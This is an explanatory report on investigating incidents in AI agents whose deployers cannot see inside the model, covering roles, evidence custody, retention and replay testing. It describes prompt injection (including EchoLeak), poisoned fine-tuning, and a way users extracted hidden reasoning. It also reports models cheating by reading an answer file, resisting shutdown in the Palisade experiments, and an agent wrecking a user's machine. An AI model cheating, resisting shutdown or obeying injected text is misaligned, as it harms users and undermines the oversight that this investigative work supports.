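# Investigating AI incidents when the deployer cannot see inside the model

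## The companies behind an AI agent and what counts as a cause

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system, so that it can take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Most companies that use agents to answer customers, write software or do routine office work did not make the model inside them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, almost all of which ran on models from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini families. Only those three companies and some Chinese developers ran agents on their own models.

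When one company runs an AI agent on a model that another company trained, it is hard to find out why the agent did harm because the evidence is split between them. The company that runs the agent has the logs, the instructions and the tools. The company that trained the model has the model's internals, the training data and often the only full copy of its reasoning. A regulator or an injured outsider may at first see almost none of this evidence.

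### One request and the companies it passes through

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) centers on a hypothetical case. A regulated financial advisory firm runs another company's assistant, which can carry out transactions as well as talk. A client might open the firm's app and ask the assistant to move some savings into something safer.

The firm is the *deployer*, the organisation that runs an agent for its own staff, customers or research. It may have bought the assistant from an application maker, a software company that turns other companies' models into finished products. The EU's AI Act calls the company behind a finished AI system its "provider", but many people also use that word for the company that trained the model, so "system provider" is a clearer name for the application maker. For example, customers of HubSpot, a business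 software company, create agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product of the platform and the business using it, and add that "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution".

The client's message goes first to the *scaffold*, the software around the model. The scaffold assembles everything the model will receive, starting with the *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's request (for instance, to recommend only products on an approved list). It adds the message, the record of the client's earlier dealings with the firm, and any matching passages from the firm's retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents. Then it sends all of this to the model.

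The model is a program whose behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The *developer* is the company that trained the model and controls the weights. The computers that run the model may belong to the developer or to a separate cloud host, which rents out computing power and may know very little about what its customers do with it.

The model returns text, which may include a *reasoning trace*, written while the model works towards an answer, and a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a tool and gives the values it needs, such as an account number and a sum. The model cannot move money by itself, so the scaffold picks out the tool call, runs it through any permission checks the firm has set up, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This loop can repeat many times for a single request.

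People outside the developer can see much more of the loop in some agents than in others. Of the 30 agents in the index, 10 gave detailed traces with visible reasoning, and another 6 gave only summaries of their reasoning.

If the transfer does damage, it may harm someone who has no contract with any of these companies, such as a bank or the owner of a website. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a service targeted by the agent can observe the harmful actions, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but cannot tell from these which company's model, which session or which customer was behind them. A regulator may get involved even later, and has to start from whatever information the others provide.

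One company can also hold several of these roles. OpenAI controls both the model and the scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it, which removes much of the difficulty. In longer chains, no single actor has a complete picture, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). Users know best what they want from the system but may not know about weaknesses that someone earlier in the chain has already found.

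Researchers who count incidents can lose sight of the developer too. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents and recorded who provided and who deployed each system. Their main analysis left out the suppliers of components such as a general-purpose model. Adding them did not change the results, but those results concern what companies tell their investors, not why a system failed.

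### Incidents and root causes

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it, an incident is an event, a circumstance or a run of events in which at least one AI system brings about harm, "directly or indirectly", through the way people developed it, the way they used it or a malfunction. The harm may be any of the following:

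- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An unauthorised transfer that takes a client's savings is an incident because it harms property. If the bank blocks the transfer in time, the OECD would call it a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are turning the OECD framework into a standard, and their working draft defines an incident more broadly. Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, gives the definition as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses. The broader definition seems better for finding causes, since a blocked transfer can reveal the same fault as a completed one.

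The OECD's reporting form has 29 items, seven of which are mandatory. The reporter has to give a title, a description and the type of harm, and say how the AI system relates to the incident, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor. The system's name and version, the organisations that developed or deployed it, and any link to the model or its training data are optional, so a report can meet the form's requirements without naming the developer.

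Engineers had terms for different kinds of causes well before AI agents existed. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) gives the example of lights that go out because a fuse has blown. The blown fuse is the proximate cause, meaning the event that directly produced the outcome. A short circuit blew the fuse, and the short circuit may have happened because the maintenance budget was too small to keep the wiring in repair. Replacing the fuse is easy, but other systems will fail in the same way unless someone deals with the budget. NASA defines a root cause as a factor whose removal or change would have prevented the outcome, and notes that there are typically several. A contributing factor may have helped produce the outcome, but removing it alone would not have prevented it.

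This test should be somewhat looser for AI, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input. Removing a bad instruction from a prompt might make a harmful action very rare without ruling it out. For an agent, then, a root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the incident or made it much less likely.

Under NASA's instructions, investigators keep asking "why" until they reach organisational factors, a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct, or a point where they lack the data to continue. A deployer is likely to reach the last two together when the questions turn to the model itself. The advisory firm can establish that the transfer went through because the model's output contained a transfer call and the permission check allowed it. It can also examine all the input the model received beforehand. But if the next "why" concerns the model's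 training, the firm has no data to answer it and could not fix any problem it found.

### Three groups of causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next: the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

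*Contextual factors* are features of the particular situation, such as how clearly the user set the task, which tools were available and working, and what information reached the agent. For example, a customer support agent may usually look up a customer's orders before it gives advice. If the order database limits how often the agent can query it, the agent will sometimes give generic advice, even though the agent itself has not changed.

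*Cognitive errors* are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent asked to add payments to a website through Stripe, a payment company, writes its own form for card details even though Stripe already supplies safer ready-made parts. Ezell and colleagues stress that the label describes behaviour and implies nothing about a human-like mind. They also hold that cognitive errors are closest to the incident and arise from the other two groups. That makes them close to what NASA calls a proximate cause, and an investigation that ends with "the agent misunderstood the request" has identified the immediate failure but not addressed what led to it.

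System factors belong to more than one company. Training belongs to the developer. The scaffold often belongs to the system provider or the deployer, and so does the system prompt when they connect to the model directly and write their own instructions.

A single incident can easily have causes in more than one company. In a *prompt injection*, for example, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will process, and the agent follows them. Ezell and colleagues describe one that makes an agent send a user's private information to a stranger. The causes are malicious text on a web page, a scaffold that failed to filter it out, and possibly training that left the model prone to obeying such text. If any one of the three were absent, the leak probably wouldn't happen, so all three pass the test for a root cause. The deployer could have blocked the page, the system provider could have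 improved the filter, and the developer could have trained the model to resist.

Each company can therefore say, truthfully, that somebody else's fix would have been enough. The removal test cannot settle that dispute, because it identifies what would have prevented the harm but does not determine who should have done it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists five candidates for responsibility without choosing among them: the agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour, the deploying organisation, the makers of the agent framework and the model's developer.

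### White-, grey- and black-box access

What an investigator can establish depends on what the investigator can get hold of. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access.

- *White-box access* covers the model's weights, its training data and the history of how the developer trained it. The typical holder is a developer examining its own model.
- *Grey-box access* covers logs, prompts, retrieval stores, tool records and configuration, without the model's internals. This is the usual position of a company that deploys someone else's model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider it the most common one in practice, and the one from which people most often first detect an incident.
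- *Black-box access* covers only inputs, outputs and outwardly visible behaviour. An outside regulator typically starts here and needs the other parties' cooperation to get any further.

They define the levels by the material an investigator can obtain, since the same party may have different access in different incidents. They also concede that access is often a mixture of levels. For example, an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or logs without the system prompt.

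White-box access may include every lower level of access for a company that builds and runs its own agent, but not necessarily for a developer whose model runs inside another firm's product. That developer can inspect the weights and still lack the firm's retrieval store, its permission settings and its record of what the transaction tool did. Each company then lacks different information about the agent.

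### The financial agent goes wrong

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's scenario, the advisory firm's assistant has a system prompt, a retrieval store, a history of each customer's interactions and a transaction tool restricted by policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Dehghantanha and Homayoun name five plausible causes.

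| Possible cause | What would have happened | Group | Who controls the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Someone planted examples favouring the product in the data for a later, more specialised round of training | System | Developer |
| Corrupted retrieved document | A false entry in the retrieval store recommends the product | Contextual | Deployer |
| Injected instructions | Text from outside directs the agent to promote the product | Contextual, with a system factor if filtering was poor | An outsider writes the text; the deployer, system provider and developer each control a defence |
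| Model update | A new version behaves differently under the same instructions | System | Developer |
| Weak permission check | The transaction tool accepts a transfer without proper approval | System or contextual | Deployer or system provider |

Most of these causes would look alike to the client. The assistant recommends a bad product in the same confident tone whether the recommendation came from a document it retrieved that morning or from its training months earlier.

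The scenario also contains two harmful outcomes, which may not share all their causes. A weak permission check could have let the transfer through, but it is unlikely to have caused weeks of bad recommendations. Even if poisoned training data caused those, investigators would still have to explain why the policy checks did not stop the transfer.

The firm may not know at first what kind of incident it is dealing with. In *AI Incident Management*, written for the US standards agency NIST and its AI centre CAISI, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two categories, with separate guidance for each. The first covers attacks on an AI system, such as data poisoning or prompt injection. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, which would include a model update that went badly.

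Dehghantanha and Homayoun insist that investigators also keep open a possibility outside the five, "benign but harmful behavior", in which nobody attacked anything and a model working as built still produces a harmful output. Their list of causes has no separate entry for *misalignment*, a model's tendency to pursue ends or use means that its developer and user did not intend. Suppose training had rewarded the model for closing sales, and it had come to push whatever product clients were readiest to buy. This misalignment would involve no attacker, so it would have to fit under the "benign" heading, where investigators could easily mistake it for an ordinary error.

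Three parties investigate the same agent and the same weeks of conversations. The firm has grey-box access, the developer has white-box access, and an outside regulator or response team has black-box access. Some of the evidence may have started to disappear before any of them began.

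## The evidence an incident leaves and who holds it

When investigators examine an ordinary computer, they collect the shortest-lived evidence first. They copy the memory before the disk because its contents are lost when the power goes off. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this *order of volatility* to AI systems, with nine layers of evidence.

| Layer | What it shows | How fast it disappears | Who normally holds it |
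|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accelerator memory (on the chips that run the model) | The model's intermediate calculations | Within a request or soon after it | Developer or cloud host |
| 2. Assembled context window | Everything the model received at one step: instructions, messages, retrieved passages | With the request, unless someone logs it | Deployer or system provider; the developer receives a copy |
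| 3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit | What the agent sent to its tools and what came back | On delivery, unless someone is recording | Deployer or system provider; each tool's operator sees its own side |
| 4. Memory of the host computers | What the scaffold and the serving software were doing | When the program ends or the machine restarts | Whoever runs each machine |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses and which model handled them | At the end of the retention period | Each company holds its own |
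| 6. Retrieval store | The documents the agent could search | Whenever someone edits or re-indexes it | Deployer or system provider |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | The sequence of actions, and what the agent carried over between sessions | When someone deletes it or the agent overwrites it | Deployer or system provider; the developer if it hosts the agent |
| 8. Weights and checkpoints (copies saved during training) | The model itself, for tests and internal inspection | Stable while the holder keeps them | Developer; also the deployer if the weights are downloadable |
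| 9. Training data and history | Where a tendency may have come from | The most stable layer | Developer |

An investigator who arrives after the event will usually find nothing in the first four layers unless someone set up recording in advance. Even then, Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider recovery from accelerator memory "largely aspirational" with current tools. The context window lasts only seconds, but it is much easier to save because the scaffold assembles it and can log a copy before sending it. Logging it is probably the most useful precaution available to a deployer, because nothing else records exactly what input the model received.

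The ranking is approximate. A retrieval store counts as more durable than a log, but a firm that updates its documents every hour could overwrite a fraudulent entry long before its logs expire. Some accelerator memory also outlasts the request. According to OpenAI's documentation on customer data, its machines may store an encrypted key-value cache for up to 24 hours. This cache holds intermediate results so that the model does not have to process the same text twice, and customers do not receive it.

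The advisory firm urgently needs to take dated copies of the retrieval store, the logs and the configuration before anyone changes them. It should also compute a cryptographic hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that will no longer match the copy if someone alters it.

### Whether the best evidence is the hardest to reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the evidence that would best explain an incident is "often the evidence least reachable to the party first affected by it". They call this the volatility reachability inversion. The deployer is close to evidence that vanishes quickly. Training data may last for years, but it stays with the developer.

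Dehghantanha and Homayoun's own scenario fits the claim, but they chose its ending. In it, the developer links the bad recommendations to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The firm can show only that the false entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the recorded policy checks ran as configured. This weakens two explanations but does not identify the cause. If the false entry had been the cause, the firm would have held the decisive document, and the developer's weights would have explained very little.

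A table in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, matches kinds of record to the three groups of causes they can reveal: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. It lists system documents, such as change logs, as evidence of system factors only. It lists reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps as evidence of all three. Activity logs can therefore reveal more kinds of cause than training records can, and a deployer can keep most of those logs itself.

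Ezell and colleagues also discuss the real case of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to make the office assistant reveal confidential data. To diagnose it, they would want logs showing the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning traces, and the change records for Microsoft's defences. They do not ask for the training data. A Copilot customer would still have had trouble getting most of this evidence, but the difficulty would have been access to Microsoft's product records rather than to the model's internals.

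The inversion therefore seems right for causes that lie in training, such as poisoned data and probably most misalignment. It holds much less well for corrupted documents, broken tools and loose permissions. It also leaves out the reasoning trace, which has no layer of its own among the nine. A trace can disappear as fast as any log and can help investigate every group of causes, but the developer usually withholds the full trace from the deployer.

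### What customers see of the reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

Anthropic has since further restricted what customers can see. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting now returns the raw reasoning. On recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty by default. Customers can get a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, but only if they ask for it in the request itself. If the advisory firm left the default in place, it will have no readable reasoning from the weeks in which its assistant went wrong. Prompting the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work either, since several of these models can refuse and label the refusal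 "reasoning_extraction".

OpenAI's practice is similar. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, customers never receive the raw reasoning. They get a summary only if they request one, and OpenAI may require them to verify their organisation first. They do learn how long the reasoning was. In one sample response, reasoning made up 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens (pieces of text) the model produced.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given commercial reasons for withholding their models' reasoning. When OpenAI released its o1 reasoning models in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage among other things. The software developer Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on the reasoning, and objected that withholding it hid key details of how the model had handled a prompt. Anthropic says it is concerned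 about *distillation*, the use of one model's output to train another. Its help article *Preserved thinking* describes how users could edit the earlier part of a conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning.

Anthropic includes an encrypted copy of the model's full reasoning in each response, and OpenAI supplies one on request. The customer cannot read this copy but returns it with the next message so that the model can continue from where it stopped. A deployer can store the copy for years but would need the developer to open it. The developer may have deleted its own records, in which case the deployer's copy could be the only one left. Anthropic describes decryption as a step in continuing a conversation. Decrypting a stored copy for an investigation would be at the developer's discretion, so a deployer should not assume it will happen.

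Anthropic also restricts the use of encrypted reasoning from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to the account that produced it or a linked one. This is partly for privacy, since a leaked transcript could otherwise expose information hidden in the reasoning. But if a regulator submitted the firm's transcript from the regulator's own account, Anthropic's system would drop the reasoning without returning an error, and the model would answer without it.

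Removing secrets or personal data from a conversation's history can also remove evidence. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* tells customers who do this to remove every block of reasoning after the first place the data appeared. A firm with good privacy reasons for doing so should still keep a sealed copy of the original if it suspects an incident.

### How long the developer keeps inputs and outputs

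In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Both periods still apply in 2026, but no longer to every model and product.

| What the customer uses | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; one of the main interfaces also stores responses for at least 30 days by default | Deletion within 30 days |
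| The most capable models | Normally the same terms, though OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers | At least 30 days |
| An agent hosted by the developer | Stored session data until the customer deletes it | Session transcripts until the customer deletes them |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or responses after the request, with exceptions | No prompts or responses after the reply, with exceptions |
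| Content needed for safety or enforcement | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to two years if automated systems flag it |

Anthropic's pages differ on how long it keeps data from ordinary requests. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the data is deleted within 30 days, whereas *API and data retention* describes conversation content as "not retained by default" except for certain models. An investigator should therefore assume the content will be kept for 30 days at most, and ask for it on the first day.

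The exception is for what Anthropic calls Covered Models, whose conversations it keeps for at least 30 days. It considers these models a substantial step up in capability and riskier if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps the conversations because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt sent in the hope that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they look.

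The advisory firm's incident built up over several weeks, so if the developer keeps conversations for only thirty days, it may have deleted the first bad ones by the time the firm calls. Automated alarms do not always shorten the delay. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

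### What zero data retention removes

Some deployers have a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the developer does not store their inputs and outputs. The agreement does not affect the deployer's own logs, but if the deployer kept none, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened, even though the developer still has the weights.

Some data can survive even under a zero data retention agreement. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that check conversations for misuse, and may keep flagged content. OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. Some features also fall outside these agreements. Anthropic stores the transcripts of agents it hosts even for customers who have zero data retention elsewhere, and OpenAI may store session data for features that are not eligible. A deployer that believes no copy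 exists should check which features its agent used.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models, while OpenAI was testing a way to do without retention for its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the version for zero-retention customers, in which the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert.

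Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a plan under which customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys, and receive alerts directly. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026, and offered eligible customers temporary zero data retention on some Covered Models in the meantime.

Both designs move custody of the conversations towards the deployer. That should help a deployer investigate its own incidents, since it would have a record it might not otherwise have kept. But a developer that wanted to know why its model misbehaved would have to ask the deployer for the conversation.

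### Version names, identifiers and retired models

An investigator also needs to know which model produced the harmful output. A response from Claude includes a message identifier and a model name, such as "claude-opus-5-5". OpenAI's responses also carry identifiers, and its list of models includes both dated names, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", and undated ones, such as "gpt-5.6-sol". Identifiers can be useful while the logs last. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier so that OpenAI can find the matching activity logs.

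The version name is still only a label that the developer assigns. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need *model version attestation*, verifiable proof of which model version and configuration produced a given output. They say it should also cover the time, the contents of the retrieval store and the conditions under which the model was running. Without it, a customer who sees the same name on two responses cannot check that nothing changed between them. In their scenario, the regulator has saved transcripts and the reported version names, and then learns that the developer has already updated the model.

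The model can change within one conversation. A router, software that chooses a model for each request, may switch it, and so may an automatic fallback after a refusal, as Anthropic warns programmers. The deployer should save the name and identifier from every response, because the name in its configuration file shows only which model it requested.

Retirement is a harder problem because a deployer that saved every input still cannot rerun a model the developer has withdrawn. It depends on the developer having kept the weights. Other evidence can disappear when a service shuts down. OpenAI shut down its video-generation interface, the Videos API, on September 24, 2026. Before the shutdown, according to OpenAI's documentation, customers had 48 hours to download each generated video, after which OpenAI kept it for 30 days for abuse monitoring.

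### How the route to the model changes custody

This is simplest when the deployer connects directly to the developer. The deployer can log what it sends and receives, the developer may have a copy for about a month, and each knows whom to contact.

Getting the model through a cloud company can change who has that second copy, and this is hard to tell from the product names. Amazon's cloud offers Claude in two ways. With Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data and handles whatever it retains. With Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the data processor, and retained data stays in Amazon's environment. According to Anthropic, Google Cloud also has two versions, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. After an incident on Bedrock, Anthropic may have the weights but no record of the conversation. The deployer would then have to ask Amazon about the logs and Anthropic about the model.

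If the advisory firm bought a finished assistant from an application maker, the maker probably holds the account with the developer, along with the response identifiers and any encrypted reasoning, which may work only in that account. The maker probably also chooses whether to request summaries, and it may have decided how long the data is kept. Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to offer their own business customers zero data retention on some Covered Models. The firm might see only the screens and exports that the product provides, and have no direct way to ask the developer for more.

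A deployer that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can collect far more evidence. It can record the context window, read the full reasoning trace and keep the same version of the model for as long as it likes. It can hash the weights to show that nobody has altered them since the incident, or compare them with a known good copy to check whether someone substituted a different model. The developer may have no record of the incident.

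The weights come without the training data or a record of how the developer used that data. If the firm did its own fine-tuning, it can search its fine-tuning examples for planted recommendations. It cannot search the data from earlier rounds of training unless the developer has published it or agrees to share it.

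## What a deployer can find out without seeing inside the model

A deployer that cannot inspect the weights can still experiment on its agent, because it controls most of what goes into the model. It can change one part of the input, rerun the situation and see whether the harm recurs. This is a fairly reliable way to identify a bad document or an ambiguous instruction. It is much less reliable for rare behaviour, and the results are weak evidence if the model has changed since the incident.

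### From saved records to a list of suspects

The advisory firm should first copy its logs and keep its system from changing by pausing document updates, software releases and automatic model upgrades. A copy of the retrieval store shows only what the store contained at the time of copying. If a fraudster added a false entry in May and deleted it in June, a copy from July won't include it, and the firm will need logged context windows or the store's edit history to find it.

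The firm can then build a single timeline of model responses, tool calls, document edits, prompt changes and software releases. It finds the first bad recommendation and looks for anything that changed shortly before it. The unauthorised transfer is a poor place to start because it happened weeks after that recommendation.

When an agent's behaviour gets worse, several things may have changed at once. For six weeks in spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that its work had got worse, but they described very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic had made three unrelated product changes, each reaching a different group of users on a different schedule. The weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* adds that the changes also affected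 the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to the model. A company whose agent was built with the kit could therefore have seen worse behaviour under an unchanged model name. A deployer should record the versions of both its scaffold and its model.

Permissions and tools are usually the quickest to check, since most are ordinary software that gives the same result every time. The firm can run the recorded transfer through a copy of its permission check and see whether the check approves it. Ezell and colleagues list other faults to look for, such as outdated software, errors the agent cannot see, and access the agent does not need. In one case, an agent with remote access to a user's computer altered the system until the machine was unusable. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, so the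 firm should read the tool descriptions the model received as well as the tools' results.

The firm then needs to list the possible causes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include some that are easy to overlook, such as a hidden trigger planted during training or the substitution of a different model. It helps to write down, before running any tests, what results each cause would produce.

| Suspected cause | What the firm would expect to find | Test available to the firm |
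|---|---|---|
| False entry in the retrieval store | Bad recommendations mainly in conversations where the scaffold retrieved the entry | Replay with the entry replaced |
| Injected instructions | Odd text in a message, web page or tool description just before the behaviour changed | Replay with the text removed |
| Ambiguous system prompt | Harm in situations where two instructions conflict | Replay with clearer wording |
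| Model update or substitution | A sudden change across unrelated clients, with nothing new in the firm's own records | Compare current output with output saved earlier |
| Weak permission check | The check approves the recorded transfer again | Submit the transfer to a copy of the check |
| A tendency from training | Harm that continues after the firm has removed everything suspicious from the input | No direct test; the firm can only eliminate alternatives |

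### Replaying the incident with one thing changed

In a replay, the firm sends the model the context window recorded just before the harmful step, with the same model version and settings. Simulated tools return the recorded results, so no money moves. If the agent acts differently this time, the firm may have no recorded result and must make up a plausible one. Long replays are less trustworthy than short ones because they are more likely to depend on made-up results.

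The firm has to repeat each replay many times and compare rates, because one replay proves very little. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probabilities behind that choice can themselves vary between identical requests, because the provider processes each request in a batch with others and may run the next one on different hardware.

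The figures in this example are invented. The firm picks one conversation in which the assistant recommended the fraudulent product. It replays the conversation 200 times with the suspect document present, then 200 times with a harmless document of similar length in its place.

| Version of the conversation | Replays | Harmful replays | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect document present | 200 | 18 | 9.0% |
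| Suspect document replaced | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |

The difference is 7.5 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary if the firm repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 200 + 0.015 × 0.985 / 200) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval is 7.5 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Replacing the document cut the rate to a sixth of its previous level, so the document meets the test for a root cause of the recommendation.

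The assistant still recommended the product in three of 200 cases (1.5%) without this document. The cause might be another document, a phrase in the system prompt, the client's earlier messages, or the model's training, so the firm should read those three transcripts closely. Three cases in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 4.3%. Even a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 bad recommendations in 10,000 similar conversations, so deleting the document would not be enough to make the assistant safe.

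The firm also cannot be certain that the document caused the original recommendation. If the document never prevents harm, it caused about 15 of the 18 harmful replays, and the real conversation could have been like one of the other three. If the firm tests twenty documents that have no effect, it should expect about one to appear harmful by chance at this standard, so any positive result needs to be checked with a fresh set of replays.

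### When causes hide one another

Changing one element at a time can miss overlapping causes. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. A legal file showed that the company's main client was using its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model raised the problem without being asked, for example by adding a warning to the email. A deployer might well treat that as an incident, whatever it thought of the model's reasons.

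Replacing the file's contents with something mundane brought the rate to zero, so the file clearly mattered. Finding out which part mattered was harder. Removing the ethically troubling content had the largest effect of any single change, reducing the rate from 65% to 35%. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden in the original conversation reduced the rate only from 65% to 59%. But once Aditya and Gerson had removed several other reasons for concern, the same change reduced it from 19% to 3%. An investigator who tested the country only in the original conversation would probably have dismissed it.

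Edits can also have unintended effects. Aditya and Gerson report that they rarely got a change right on the first attempt, because the model often interpreted it differently from what they meant. This is a good reason to replace a suspect document with a harmless one rather than delete it, since a gap may also affect the model's behaviour. A deployer should read some of the new transcripts before trusting the rates.

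### Behaviour too rare to replay

Suppose an agent makes an unauthorised transfer once in every 2,000 conversations. The probability of seeing no such transfer in *n* replays is (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 6,000. With 200 replays, the deployer would have less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

Finding the cause takes even more replays. In 6,000 replays with a suspect document, the firm would expect about three harmful transfers. If it then saw none in 6,000 replays without the document, the difference could easily be luck. To meet the usual 5% standard, it would need at least six transfers with the document and none without it. Even if removing the document eliminated the behaviour completely, the firm would need about 12,000 replays of each version to have a slightly better than even chance of seeing that result. A large deployer can still run into this problem often,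 because 100,000 conversations a week would produce about 50 such transfers.

Restarting a run closer to the harmful step can make the behaviour much easier to reproduce. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, a model had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs. When they restarted the model from the first paragraph of its reasoning in one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29 runs. They could do this because they had the full reasoning trace. A deployer that receives only a summary has to restart from an earlier point, where the behaviour may still be rare.

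### When a clearer prompt changes the diagnosis

Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a set of maths problems. This could have been a sign of self-preservation, a serious form of misalignment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda reexamined the behaviour that year in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, using a close copy of Palisade's set-up.

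Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep running a command that supplied the next problem, and to submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, the model received a warning that the next use would shut the machine down. Continuing as instructed would therefore prevent it from submitting its answers. They changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

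| Instructions given at the start | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

They counted a run as a failure if the model looked at a file before shutting down, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs. When the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were trying to finish the task and did not know which instruction took priority.

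One reader doubted that ambiguity was the whole explanation, replying that a model might recognise that avoiding shutdown helps it achieve its goals but give explicit instructions more weight. On this view, the clearer prompt would suppress the reasoning in one situation without removing it. Some resistance also remained after Palisade tried to clarify the instructions, though Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own. Even 1,000 compliant runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%.

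The experiment gives a deployer a practical answer even if that dispute continues. The ambiguous prompt was a root cause, and the deployer could correct it the same day. But the model's tendency to put the task ahead of a shutdown instruction also passes the removal test, so fixing the prompt does not rule out the model as a cause. Another deployer's ambiguous prompt could lead to the same problem.

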